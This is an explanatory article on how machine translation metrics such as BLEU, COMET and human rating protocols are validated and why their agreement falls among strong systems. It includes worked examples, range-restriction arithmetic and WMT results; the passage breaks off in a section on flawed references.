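# What the failure of machine translation metrics predicts about human raters

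## How translations are scored and how the scorers are checked

Machine translation evaluation measures how well computer programs translate. For about two decades, researchers mostly did this by having a computer compare a program's output with a human translation of the same text. The comparison took seconds, and while systems were poor, it ranked them in much the same order as human judges did. As systems became good, it stopped distinguishing the better ones from the worse, and the inexpensive raters used to check it proved unreliable soon afterwards. AI developers now rely in a similar way on human preference judgments, in which people pick the better of two answers. Those judgments may fail next, and translation offers an unusually long record of how such a failure happens.

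A scorer can fail by losing resolution or by reversing the ranking. Suppose system B translates better than system A. When a scorer loses resolution, noise hides the difference, so it puts B ahead on one batch of texts and A ahead on the next, and its ranking is close to a coin toss. A reversed scorer puts A ahead on nearly every batch. More ratings can compensate for noise as long as some signal remains, but with a reversed scorer they only narrow the error bars around the wrong answer. A team that chooses its models with a noisy scorer wastes effort, while one that uses a reversed scorer makes its product worse. A scorer that no longer separates systems of different quality is usually called saturated, but that term by itself doesn't specify whether the ranking has become random or reversed.

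### BLEU

BLEU was the standard metric for most of this period. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in 2002, in *BLEU*, as an inexpensive substitute for human judges. Its premise is that a machine translation is good to the extent that it resembles a professional human translation, called the reference. A metric that scores output by comparing it with a reference is called reference-based. BLEU makes the comparison by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

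BLEU starts by computing precision, the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference. By this measure alone, the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips the count, which means it counts each word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference (or, with several references, in the one that uses it most). "The" occurs twice, so the score drops to 2/7. BLEU repeats the clipped count for runs of two, three and four words. It adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. Matches on single words roughly indicate whether the content is there, and matches on longer runs whether the text is fluent.

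BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four, that is, the fourth root of their product. Precision falls off roughly exponentially as the runs get longer, so in an ordinary average the single words would swamp the rest. (A side effect is that one zero among the four makes the whole score zero.) There remains the problem of very short output: the two words "of the" can have perfect precision. So BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the total length of the output, c, and of the reference, r:

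BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Output half as long as the reference loses about 63% of its score this way. Output that is too long needs no separate penalty, because the extra words already lower the precisions.

The weakness shows in translations of the German sentence "Die Sitzung wurde verschoben, weil der Minister krank war", for which the reference is "The meeting was postponed because the minister was ill". One system writes "They postponed the meeting because the minister was sick", which is correct. Another writes "The meeting was postponed because the minister was late", which gets the reason wrong. All three English sentences have nine words, so the brevity penalty is 1.

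| Run length | Correct paraphrase | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7/9 | 8/9 |
| 2 words | 4/8 | 7/8 |
| 3 words | 2/7 | 6/7 |
| 4 words | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.86 |

The four fractions for the paraphrase multiply to 1/54, and the fourth root of that gives a score of 0.37. The fractions for the mistranslation multiply to 5/9, which gives 0.86. The paraphrase is correct but loses nearly two thirds of the possible score for using a synonym and a different sentence structure, while the mistranslation loses only 0.14 because its factual error affects a single word.

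Papineni and colleagues knew about this problem. They noted that the phrase "East Asian economy" is penalised if every reference has "economy of East Asia", and a human translator in their own data scored only 0.26 against two references. They argued that BLEU should be read over a whole test set, not sentence by sentence, because the effect then lowers every system's score equally and cancels out in the comparison. This defence is reasonable when systems differ mainly in how many words they get right. It weakens when they all get the words right and differ in how freely they phrase things, because some systems are then penalised more than others.

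Later string-matching metrics mostly change the unit they match. chrF, which WMT still uses as a baseline, matches sequences of characters instead of words, so a differently inflected form of the right word gets partial credit.

### Learned metrics and quality estimation

A learned metric replaces the counting with a neural network that predicts the score a human rater would give. COMET-22 takes in the source, the translation and the reference, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and outputs a single score. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), COMET-22 was trained on human ratings that the conference collected between 2017 and 2019, plus one further corpus. Google's MetricX-25 started from a 12-billion-parameter language model and was trained on ratings from 2015 to 2023.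 Those ratings came from two different human protocols, so MetricX-25 has an extra input that specifies which kind of score to predict. Its output is a prediction of what raters would have given under that protocol, rather than a measure of general quality.

In principle, such a network handles the paraphrase above much better, since "sick" and "ill" have similar representations. It can also score a translation from the source text alone, without a reference, which is called quality estimation. COMETKiwi is a learned metric of this kind. A more recent variety is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the translation and a written instruction to grade it, with no special training on human scores. Quality estimation works even on text that no human has translated, and it can't inherit a mistake from a reference, though it can still make mistakes about the source.

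### What human raters do

Raters at the first WMT campaigns, many of whom were participants in the competition, graded adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency on five-point scales. From 2008 they ranked several outputs against one another. Direct assessment, in which a rater reads one translation and scores it from 0 to 100, became the official method in 2017. Its continuous scale comes from *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013). Organisers average the scores for each system, usually after standardising them per rater so that a harsh rater does not unfairly lower the averages of the systems they scored.

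*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that WMT 2020 used different raters depending on the direction of translation. A mix of researchers and translators scored translations out of English by comparing them with the source. Crowd workers scored translations into English by comparing them with the reference rather than the source, in effect making the same comparison as a reference-based metric.

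MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, is much more demanding. Professional translators see the whole document, highlight each error, and label it with a type (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or local convention) and a severity. A formula, rather than the rater, then produces the overall score. In the version by Freitag and colleagues, a major error counts 5, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. Raters mark at most five errors per passage, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. A translator working this way would presumably find no errors in the paraphrase about the minister's illness and one major error in its rival, reversing BLEU's ranking. The weights are partly a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and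 separating the systems. Because that reason is statistical, the weight is weak evidence of how much an error harms a reader.

The drawback of MQM is its cost. Trained MQM raters can charge twice what translators or bilingual speakers do, and each passage takes longer, so an MQM score may cost up to ten times as much as a direct assessment. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues designed a compromise, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). The rater marks each error span as minor or major, without naming its type, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still in view. Translators or bilingual speakers can do this without MQM training. The instructions at WMT in 2025 described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect".

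To test whether ESA, the cheaper protocol, was good enough, Kocmi and colleagues had ESA raters and a new group of MQM raters score 13 sets of English–German translations that WMT had already scored with MQM. When the sets were compared two at a time, both new rounds picked the same winner as the original round in 74 of the 78 pairs (94.9%). But the new MQM raters marked 0.53 errors per passage, compared with 3.37 in the original round. Since the protocol and texts were the same, Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the raters.

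*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as translation graders, calls MQM and ESA the de facto gold standards of WMT. The newest variant shows several translations of the same document side by side. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked error spans and gave scores this way, using a scale with five-point steps and a written description for each band. A score of 45 to 60, for example, means that the text is usable only after substantial revision. Raters needed an average of 54 seconds per passage with three translations on the screen, against 78 seconds when they saw one at a time. They still give each translation an absolute score, whereas chatbot evaluations often ask a crowd which of two answers they prefer and use a statistical model to turn the votes into a ranking.

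### Measuring agreement

Researchers check a scorer by having it and a more trusted judge rate the same translations, then measuring how well the two agree. They use this method, called meta-evaluation, because nobody can check a scorer against quality itself. The table below gives invented average scores for four systems, from human raters and from two metrics, X and Y.

| | Human raters | Metric X | Metric Y |
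|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 88 | 41 | 40 |
| System B | 86 | 43 | 41 |
| System C | 80 | 40 | 43 |
| System D | 50 | 24 | 24 |
| Pearson correlation with humans | | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's tau | | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 5/6 | 3/6 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points fall to a straight line in a plot of the metric's scores against the human ones. It is 1 for a perfect upward-sloping line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect downward-sloping line. Pairwise accuracy is the share of the six system pairs that the metric and the humans rank in the same order. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. If there are no ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.

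Metric X swaps A and B and gets everything else right. Metric Y ranks the three good systems in reverse order, but its Pearson correlation is still 0.94 because D is so far below the others that any metric which scores D low will correlate well. Without D, Y's correlation drops to −1.00. Pairwise accuracy is harder to inflate, and it also helps distinguish loss of resolution from reversal. Loss of resolution moves pairwise accuracy towards 50%, the level expected from random guessing, while reversal pushes it below 50% and keeps it there as the sample grows.

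Plain pairwise accuracy, which WMT used from 2021 to 2023, penalizes a metric as much for swapping A and B, which are two points apart, as for swapping A and D, which are further apart. Its successor, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the statistical certainty of each pair's ranking under the metric with its certainty under the human scores. A metric therefore gets credit for showing no clear winner where the human scores show none either.

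The agreement described so far is at the system level, where each system gets one average score. Segment-level agreement concerns single passages and is harder to reach because errors have no chance to average out. It is also easy to mismeasure, because pooling all passages into a single Pearson correlation rewards a metric merely for predicting that difficult passages will get worse translations. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that, on English–German data, a dummy metric that uses only the source text correlated with human scores at 0.26, compared with 0.15 for BLEU. The dummy's correlation falls to zero when translations are compared only with other translations of the same passage. Rank-based statistics such as Kendall's tau make this comparison, but they count a trivial difference as much as a grave one. Dilanni and Deutsch therefore proposed pairwise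 difference Pearson, a correlation over the differences in score between translations of the same passage.

WMT adopted that statistic in 2026, alongside soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results in which chrF reaches 0.89 at system level and 0.60 at segment level. The top-ranked submission, the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash working without a reference, reaches 0.92 and 0.74. The system-level figures are accuracies and the segment-level figures are correlations, so the drop from one to the other means little, but the gap between the two scorers is clearly wider on single passages. chrF, which counts shared characters, therefore still ranks a mixed field of systems respectably, though these results don't show how well it ranks the best of them.

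BLEU's own validation resembled the toy table. Papineni and colleagues compared English translations of Chinese news by three commercial programs and two humans, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native speakers of English rated the translations for readability alone, and ten native speakers of Chinese rated them alongside the source. None of the twenty raters was a professional translator. BLEU scores correlated with the first group's ratings at 0.99 and with the second's at 0.96. These high correlations rest on five points, with the programs at one end (BLEU scores of 0.05 to 0.09) and the humans at the other (0.19 and 0.26).

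The paper said that a metric must be able to tell apart two human translations of different quality if it is to stay valid as machines approach human level. BLEU did separate the two human translators, and the readers who judged only the English agreed with it. The readers who also had the Chinese found no statistically reliable difference. The two groups of readers therefore disagreed on the only comparison in the data between two human translators, and the experiment could not settle which group was right. The bibliography *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics* records related warnings from 2003. Akiba and colleagues found that BLEU correlated strongly with human judgments only among systems of a similar type. Culy and Riehemann, and separately Popescu-Belis, found that the correlation tended to be weaker when human translators were compared with machines.

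### What WMT runs each year

Most of the evidence comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which held its first evaluation campaign in 2006. WMT (2025) conducted ten shared tasks, which are competitions on common data. In the central one, the general translation task, organisers publish documents that no system has seen, and teams have about two weeks to send back translations. The organisers add output from online services and large language models, and human raters score the results. A second task uses the same translations to test metrics. Developers receive the texts and return scores before the human ratings are complete, and the organisers rank the metrics by their agreement with those ratings. In 2025 the metrics task covered 48 scorers and 16 language pairs.

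For its 2026 round, WMT (2026) announced 23 language pairs and planned for human raters to evaluate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, with no preliminary ranking by metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had published such a ranking the year before but warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, and that the human ranking would supersede it. References also have a smaller role. WMT now encourages translators to edit machine output when they produce a reference, and many language pairs have no human reference.

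The only way to validate a metric is to compare it with human scores, and the procedure for collecting those scores has changed several times. The judgments that WMT (2026) lists from past metrics and evaluation tasks include relative rankings for 2008 to 2015, direct assessments for 2016 to 2022, MQM for 2020 to 2024 and ESA for 2025, with contrastive ESA as the standard for 2026. A reported correlation of 0.9 "with human judgment" is therefore a correlation with the scores of particular people who followed one of these procedures. If those people miss a real difference between two systems, the comparison favors a metric that also misses it over one that detects it. Learned metrics depend on human scores for training as well as testing.

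## Why agreement falls when only strong systems are compared

The correlation between a scorer and human judgments depends on both the scorer and the systems being compared. Even a rough scorer will put most systems in order if they range from terrible to excellent. If they are all good, the differences in quality may be smaller than the scorer's errors, and the correlation drops even though the scorer hasn't changed. Statisticians call this range restriction. It was bound to lower every metric's measured agreement with human judgments as machine translation improved, so it is the first explanation to check before concluding that a metric has failed.

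### The arithmetic of a narrow range

Suppose a metric's score rises in a straight line with a system's quality, apart from a random error, and the scores of all the systems have a variance of 1 (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread). If the metric correlates with quality at r = 0.9, quality accounts for r² = 0.81 of that variance and error for the remaining 0.19.

Now keep only systems of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of quality shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. The part of the variance that comes from quality shrinks to 0.81u², while the error stays at 0.19. The new correlation is the square root of quality's share of the total:

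r' = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With u = 0.3, this is 0.27 divided by 0.51, or about 0.53. With u = 0.1, it is about 0.20. The metric makes errors of the same size throughout.

The formula assumes that the line has the same slope at every level of quality, that the errors are equally large at every level and unrelated to quality, and that whoever narrows the field selects systems by quality, not metric score. It gives the correlation to expect in a large sample, and correlations in small samples vary widely around that value.

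It also treats quality as known, whereas researchers only have human ratings, which contain noise of their own. The reliability of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality:

reliability = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

If the noise is independent from one rating to the next, reliability is also the expected correlation between two separate rounds of rating. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a quality variance of 1, reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.80. If the quality variance shrinks to 0.1, reliability falls to 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29. The raters are equally careful in both cases, but they seem to agree much less in the second.

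The two effects multiply. A metric that correlates at 0.9 with true quality would correlate with these ratings at about 0.80 over the full field and about 0.29 over the narrow one. Even a perfect metric could reach only 0.53 over the narrow field, which is the square root of the ratings' reliability there.

Organisers can reduce rater noise by collecting more ratings. Averaging ten independent ratings per system cuts the noise variance to 0.025, which brings reliability in the narrow field back to 0.80. Adding more test text reduces the metric's own error less, because part of that error is specific to each system. If a system tends to paraphrase, BLEU will penalise it on every test set.

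### The strongest systems at WMT in 2019

In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) showed how much a metric's correlation can depend on the weaker systems. For 233 systems across 18 language pairs, they computed each metric's Pearson correlation with direct assessment scores within each pair. They then repeated the calculation on smaller and smaller sets of the systems with the highest direct assessment scores, down to the top four.

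For English–German, BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 0.969 across all 22 systems, but below 0.5 for the top ten and negative for the top six and the top four. One very poor system accounted for much of the agreement across the full set. Ma and colleagues found a clear downward trend in seven of the 18 language pairs, where the correlations of most newer metrics fell along with BLEU's. They concluded that, if the human assessment was sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

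There were exceptions, though. English–Czech, English–Gujarati, English–Russian and Kazakh–English showed no strong decline, and for English–Chinese the correlations rose as the field narrowed.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) tested whether metrics agree less with human raters because the strongest systems translate so well. In four language pairs, the best systems of 2019 came close to human translators. If high quality were the cause, the correlation between metrics and raters should fall most in these four. It did fall for German–English and English–German, but held steady for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the top systems were far below human quality. This pattern fits better with the idea that agreement depends on how close the systems are to one another than with the idea that it depends on how good they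 are.

Mathur and colleagues also pointed out that the top-N method changes the number of systems as well as their quality. They instead moved a window of fixed size up the ranking, from the worst systems to the best. For German–English, with four systems in the window, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth. On the top four, which include three of the same systems, the correlation was −1.

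Chance can easily produce such swings. With four systems and normally distributed scores, a metric unrelated to quality is equally likely to produce any correlation between −1 and 1. A metric whose true correlation is 0.53 will show a negative correlation in about 18% of such samples, and one whose true correlation is 0.20 will do so in about 37%. The negative values for the top four English–German systems are therefore weak evidence that BLEU's true correlation with quality was negative. The results were steadier with windows of eight systems, and Mathur and colleagues found no consistent trend with quality. They judged the typical 10 to 15 systems per language pair too few to settle whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve.

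The paper's results on outliers were firmer. It divided the distance between each system's human score and the median by the median absolute deviation (a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect), and excluded systems for which the result exceeded 2.5. English–German had two such systems. The table shows the correlations with and without outliers, next to what the range restriction formula gives for u = 0.35, a value chosen to fit the first five rows.

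| English–German metric | All 22 systems | Without the 2 outliers | Formula, u = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

The first five metrics compare the output with a reference. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, while YiSi-1 and ESIM use neural representations of meaning. The same reduction in the spread of quality accounts for the fall in all five correlations to within 0.03, so we need not assume that any of the metrics works worse on the remaining 20 systems. The wider spread across the full set also explains why BLEU looked nearly as good as ESIM there. BLEU's correlation of 0.97 leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained and ESIM's 0.99 leaves about 2%, but this threefold difference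 in error shows up clearly only when the systems are closer in quality.

YiSi-2, which compares the output with the source text and uses no reference, does not fit this pattern. Its correlation was 0.92 on the full set of systems and should still have been about 0.65 on the narrower set, but it was about zero. With 20 systems, chance would produce such a fall roughly once in a thousand samples. The assumption of a constant slope fails for YiSi-2, because it gave the worst system a low score but had no measurable relation to quality among the others. Its high correlation on the full set came from that one system.

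Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati–English, most metrics gave one poor system too high a score, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.83 to 0.97.

### Good and bad passages

In *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, Fomicheva and Specia (2019) tested metrics on single passages and found that they coped better with good translations than with bad ones. Many researchers had assumed the opposite, since a good translation can differ from the reference in wording and lose points for it.

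The study used 3,360 passages that systems at WMT in 2016 had translated into English. Each passage had up to 15 crowd ratings of how much of the reference's meaning it kept. The study split the passages at the median human score and computed each metric's correlation within each half. The last column below again gives the result of the range restriction formula. If human scores follow a bell curve, each half keeps about 60% of the full spread, so the formula gives the same value for both halves.

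| Metric | All passages | Worse half | Better half | Better half without exact matches | Formula for either half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| chrF | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Meteor | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| DPMFcomb | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Meteor extends word matching to stems, synonyms and paraphrases, and DPMFcomb is a trained combination of many older metrics. The correlation is lower within each half than across the whole set, as expected when the range is restricted. Once passages identical to the reference are removed, the correlation in the better half is about what the formula predicts, but in the worse half it is clearly lower than predicted, especially for BLEU.

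One reason is that a bad translation shares so few words with the reference that a string-matching metric has few matches to score. Fomicheva and Specia give two examples translated from Turkish. One system turned a sentence meaning "And they are angry at Washington, too" into "And Washington also angry". Another left half of a sentence about digestion untranslated. BLEU gave them almost the same score, 0.07 and 0.05, but the raters put the second far below the first.

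The other reason is that people disagree more about bad translations. When two raters scored the same passage from 0 to 100, their scores differed by 34 points on average for passages in the lower half of the scale and by 24 points for those in the upper half. When the same rater scored a passage twice, the scores differed by 18 points in the lower half and 12 in the upper. The scale may account for some of this, because a passage can only average close to 100 if nearly everyone gives it a high score. Still, the ratings seem noisier at the bottom, so the assumption that errors are equal at every level also fails, with smaller errors for good translations.

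These results are consistent with the ones for whole systems. Fomicheva and Specia compared translations of different sentences, and the better half still ranged from passable to flawless. The best systems differ much less from one another. The better half was also better only relative to what systems produced in 2016. A metric can therefore be more accurate on good translations than on bad ones and still be unable to rank the leading systems.

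### What a falling correlation shows about a judge

The arithmetic applies to people as well as to software. Suppose crowd workers' scores for a varied set of chatbots correlate at 0.9 with experts' scores. If developers retire the weak chatbots and the spread in quality shrinks to 30% of its original size, the correlation should fall to about 0.53, even though the crowd workers haven't changed. Their agreement with one another will fall for the same reason. A company that blamed the raters for this might replace people who are as good as before. Researchers have seen similar falls among the best systems at WMT in 2025 and in the evaluation of summaries, and the narrower range partly explains each one.

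A judge whose error hasn't changed is still less dependable when the difference between systems is small, which matters to anyone choosing between the two best. The calculation helps identify the remedy. If a narrow range and rater noise explain the whole fall in agreement, more ratings may be enough. If the fall is much larger than they explain, as it was for YiSi-2, the judge was probably never sensitive to the remaining differences, and more of its ratings won't help. YiSi-2 also shows the risk of validating raters on an easy mixture of good and bad answers, since a judge can pass such a test just by spotting the bad ones.

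Range restriction can weaken the expected correlation but cannot reverse its sign. In the formula, r' always has the same sign as r and approaches zero as u shrinks. A negative value in one small sample may be due to chance, but a correlation that stays negative over many systems must have another cause.

When only a few systems are compared, BLEU can rank them in the wrong order however many texts are used. It may score a system that paraphrases below a worse one on every test set, because its error for that system is larger than the gap in quality. Across many systems, such errors raise some good systems and lower others, so the correlation ends up near zero. For the correlation to be negative, the errors must be related to quality, as they would be if better systems paraphrased more and BLEU penalised them for it.

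### Comparing systems two at a time

Since developers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) proposed judging metrics by pairwise accuracy. This limits the influence of outliers. Among 22 systems, one terrible system appears in only 21 of the 231 pairs, so ranking it correctly contributes about 9% of the score.

Pairwise accuracy falls when systems become more alike, because random errors decide the outcome of more pairs. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,530 pairs of systems that Microsoft had compared using human raters. BLEU agreed with the raters on 73.9% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 and on 61.3% of those from 2022 and 2023. COMETKiwi's agreement fell from 84.3% to 74.5%, and every other metric in the study also declined. Closer systems are one likely cause, but the later data also covered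 more subjects and came from a different rating procedure, and the study can't separate these effects.

A single accuracy figure also leaves out the size of the differences between systems. Mathur and colleagues tested 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019 for statistically significant differences in both metric and human scores. Human raters found a significant difference in about half of the pairs where BLEU showed none. They found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs where BLEU showed one of up to 3 points. Even when the BLEU difference was 3 to 5 points, raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points.

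More than half of the errors made by any one of the five metrics were made by all five, so using several metrics offers less protection than it seems to. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human scores, which would make every metric look wrong at once.

Kocmi and colleagues asked how large a difference in metric scores must be before people are likely to agree with it. They sorted their pairs by the size of the difference, measured accuracy among the 300 pairs nearest to each size, and fitted a smooth curve. The table gives the differences needed, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

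| Agreement with human raters | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

These averages combine two kinds of comparison with very different results. When one system was an improved version of the other, a gain of 2 BLEU points matched the human verdict about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the two systems, the same gain matched it only about 55% of the time. Two versions of one system probably phrase most things similarly, so BLEU's errors largely cancel. Papineni and colleagues had hoped the errors would cancel in general, but they don't between unrelated systems. The thresholds also come from a period when almost none of the systems were large language models.

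WMT's metrics task adopted several of these ideas. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) dropped Pearson correlation from the official ranking and left out one system that was far worse than the rest. To score metrics on whole systems, they adopted soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this method computes one p-value from the metric's scores and another from the human scores, using them to measure how certain each ranking is. The metric earns 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human scores are nearly tied, with a p-value of 0.45, a metric with a p-value of 0.40 earns 0.95, while a metric whose scores indicate the same ranking with near certainty, with a p-value of 0.02, earns only 0.57.

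Freitag and colleagues also estimated how far apart two systems' metric scores must be for an 80% chance that their professional MQM scores differ significantly. For BLEU, this threshold was 5.4 points in English–German, 11 in English–Spanish and 1.4 in Japanese–Chinese. The COMET-22 threshold varied much less, from 1.7 to 2.1 points on the 0-to-100 scale. BLEU's English–Spanish threshold is unreliable. When they left out one system at a time and tested the threshold on it, the share of correct predictions ranged from 0 to 100%.

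These thresholds differ from those of Kocmi and colleagues partly because they are for predicting a significant difference in human scores, not just a difference in the same direction. For BLEU, both sets of thresholds are higher than what a significance test on the metric's own scores requires. In English–German, a BLEU difference of 0.97 points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant by that test, compared with the 5.4 points needed for the human scores. For COMET-22, the 0.56 points that Kocmi and colleagues found necessary for 80% agreement are close to the 0.43 to 0.55 points that such a test requires. A significance test on BLEU scores only shows that BLEU would probably rank the two systems the same way on similar texts. With a large enough test set, almost any difference will pass it, including one that no reader would notice.

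## What happens when the human reference is no longer the best translation

A metric's scores can keep correlating negatively with human judgments across many systems only if the metric's errors are related to translation quality. In reference-based metrics, the reference could cause such errors, because closeness to it is a reasonable substitute for quality only if the reference is better than every system's translation.

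### A model of closeness to a reference

Suppose translation quality is a position on a line, the reference is at 80, and a system's score is its distance from the reference with a minus sign. A system that improves from 60 to 70 raises its score from −20 to −10, and at 80 it reaches the maximum score of 0. If it improves further, to 90, its score falls back to −10, the same as at 70. Every improvement above 80 lowers the score, so the score ranks systems that are better than the reference in reverse order of quality.

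Translations don't lie on a line, though. A sentence has many correct translations, and two translators can each avoid the other's mistakes. A richer model allows for this. Suppose a text has many points where a translation can be right or wrong. The reference is right at a share a of them and the system at a share p, independently of each other. Where both are right, they use the same wording with probability m. Where both are wrong, they make the same mistake with probability s. Where only one is right, they can't match. On average, the system matches the reference at this share of the points:

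match = a·p·m + (1 − a)·(1 − p)·s

As p rises, the match changes at a rate of a·m − (1 − a)·s. With a = 0.9, m = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the rate is 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42. This rate is positive and doesn't depend on p, so the score keeps rising after a system becomes better than the reference. A system that is right 97% of the time outscores one that is right 95% of the time, even though both are better than the reference.

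But improving from 95% to 97% only raises the match from 0.429 to 0.437. If the better system also phrases things a little more freely, so that m is 0.45 instead of 0.50, its match drops to 0.394. Here the difference in phrasing changes the match about five times as much as the difference in quality. The ranking at the top is therefore mostly noise, unless better systems tend to phrase things more freely, in which case it reverses.

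The rate turns negative when a·m is smaller than (1 − a)·s, which requires a reference that is often wrong and systems that repeat its mistakes. That is unlikely over a whole text, but strong systems differ mainly on the hardest points, where the reference may be right only 40% of the time. If weaker systems often make the same mistakes as the translator, with s at 0.6, the rate is 0.20 − 0.36, or −0.16, and each correction lowers the score. An idiom that both the translator and the weaker systems translate word for word would have this effect.

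### How references compare with the systems

A reference can distort a ranking without containing any mistakes, as *BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) argued. According to *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), the 2020 paper showed that standard human references reward translationese, the stiff language of translations that keep close to the source's wording and structure. Metrics ranked the systems differently when paraphrased references replaced the standard ones. In the model's terms, a literal system has a higher m against a literal reference than an idiomatic system does.

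References also contain mistakes. In WMT's MQM campaigns, professionals mark errors in the human reference as well as in the system output, so the reference gets a rank too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these ranks for three years.

| Campaign | Rank of the reference | Passages with a marked error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German (two references) | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30% and 36% |
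| 2022 English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 English–German | 1 of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 English–German (two references) | 6 and 9 of 19 | 42% and 48% |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 32% |

A reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The language pairs changed between years, which could explain part of the shift, but the same decline appears in English–German, the only pair present in all three years. Rank is more informative here than the share of passages with errors, which also depends on how strict the raters were. The 2022 English–Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its passages and still came first, while the 2024 English–Spanish reference had errors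 in only 19% and came eighth.

The margins vary too. In Japanese–Chinese, the reference averaged 1.38 error points per passage against 1.25 for the best system, a gap so small that other raters might have reversed the order. The 2023 Chinese–English reference was plainly poor, with 4.86 points against 2.10.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human references reached the winning cluster, the top group in the significance tests, in six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In five of those six, the reference was alone at the top. For English–Icelandic, the reference scored 87.5 out of 100, and the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 77.6. But for English–Russian, the reference scored 70.5, which put it around tenth place, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4.

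These ranks describe particular commissioned translations, which aren't the best that humans can do. Different agencies supplied the translations for different languages, and such translations may not get the revision that a published or sworn translation does. The organisers also chose many of the source texts for their difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that the raters' taste in style and vocabulary may have influenced the result.

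A second annotation of English–Serbian gives some support to that last caveat. A researcher with translation experience re-marked the errors in nine translations of 40 documents, and also marked passages that were exceptionally idiomatic. These passages made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the official ranking may have underrated the human translation. Gemini still came out clearly ahead. The most idiomatic translation, at 5.7%, came from GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that made many grammatical errors. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that free phrasing and quality are only loosely related. In the model, a loose relation adds noise at the top of the ranking more than it reverses the order.

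### What a worse reference does to the ranking

To measure the effect of a flawed reference, Kim and colleagues took 705 passages in each of three language pairs (English into German, Chinese and Korean) and damaged the references in seven ways, including typos, untranslated fragments, an added sentence, a reversed negation and swapped names. The translations stayed the same, so any change in their scores came from the reference. For five of the seven kinds of damage, the ranking of nine translation systems barely changed, with at most 2 of the 36 pairs switching order. The model predicts this, since the systems' translations didn't share the damage and their scores all fell by similar amounts.

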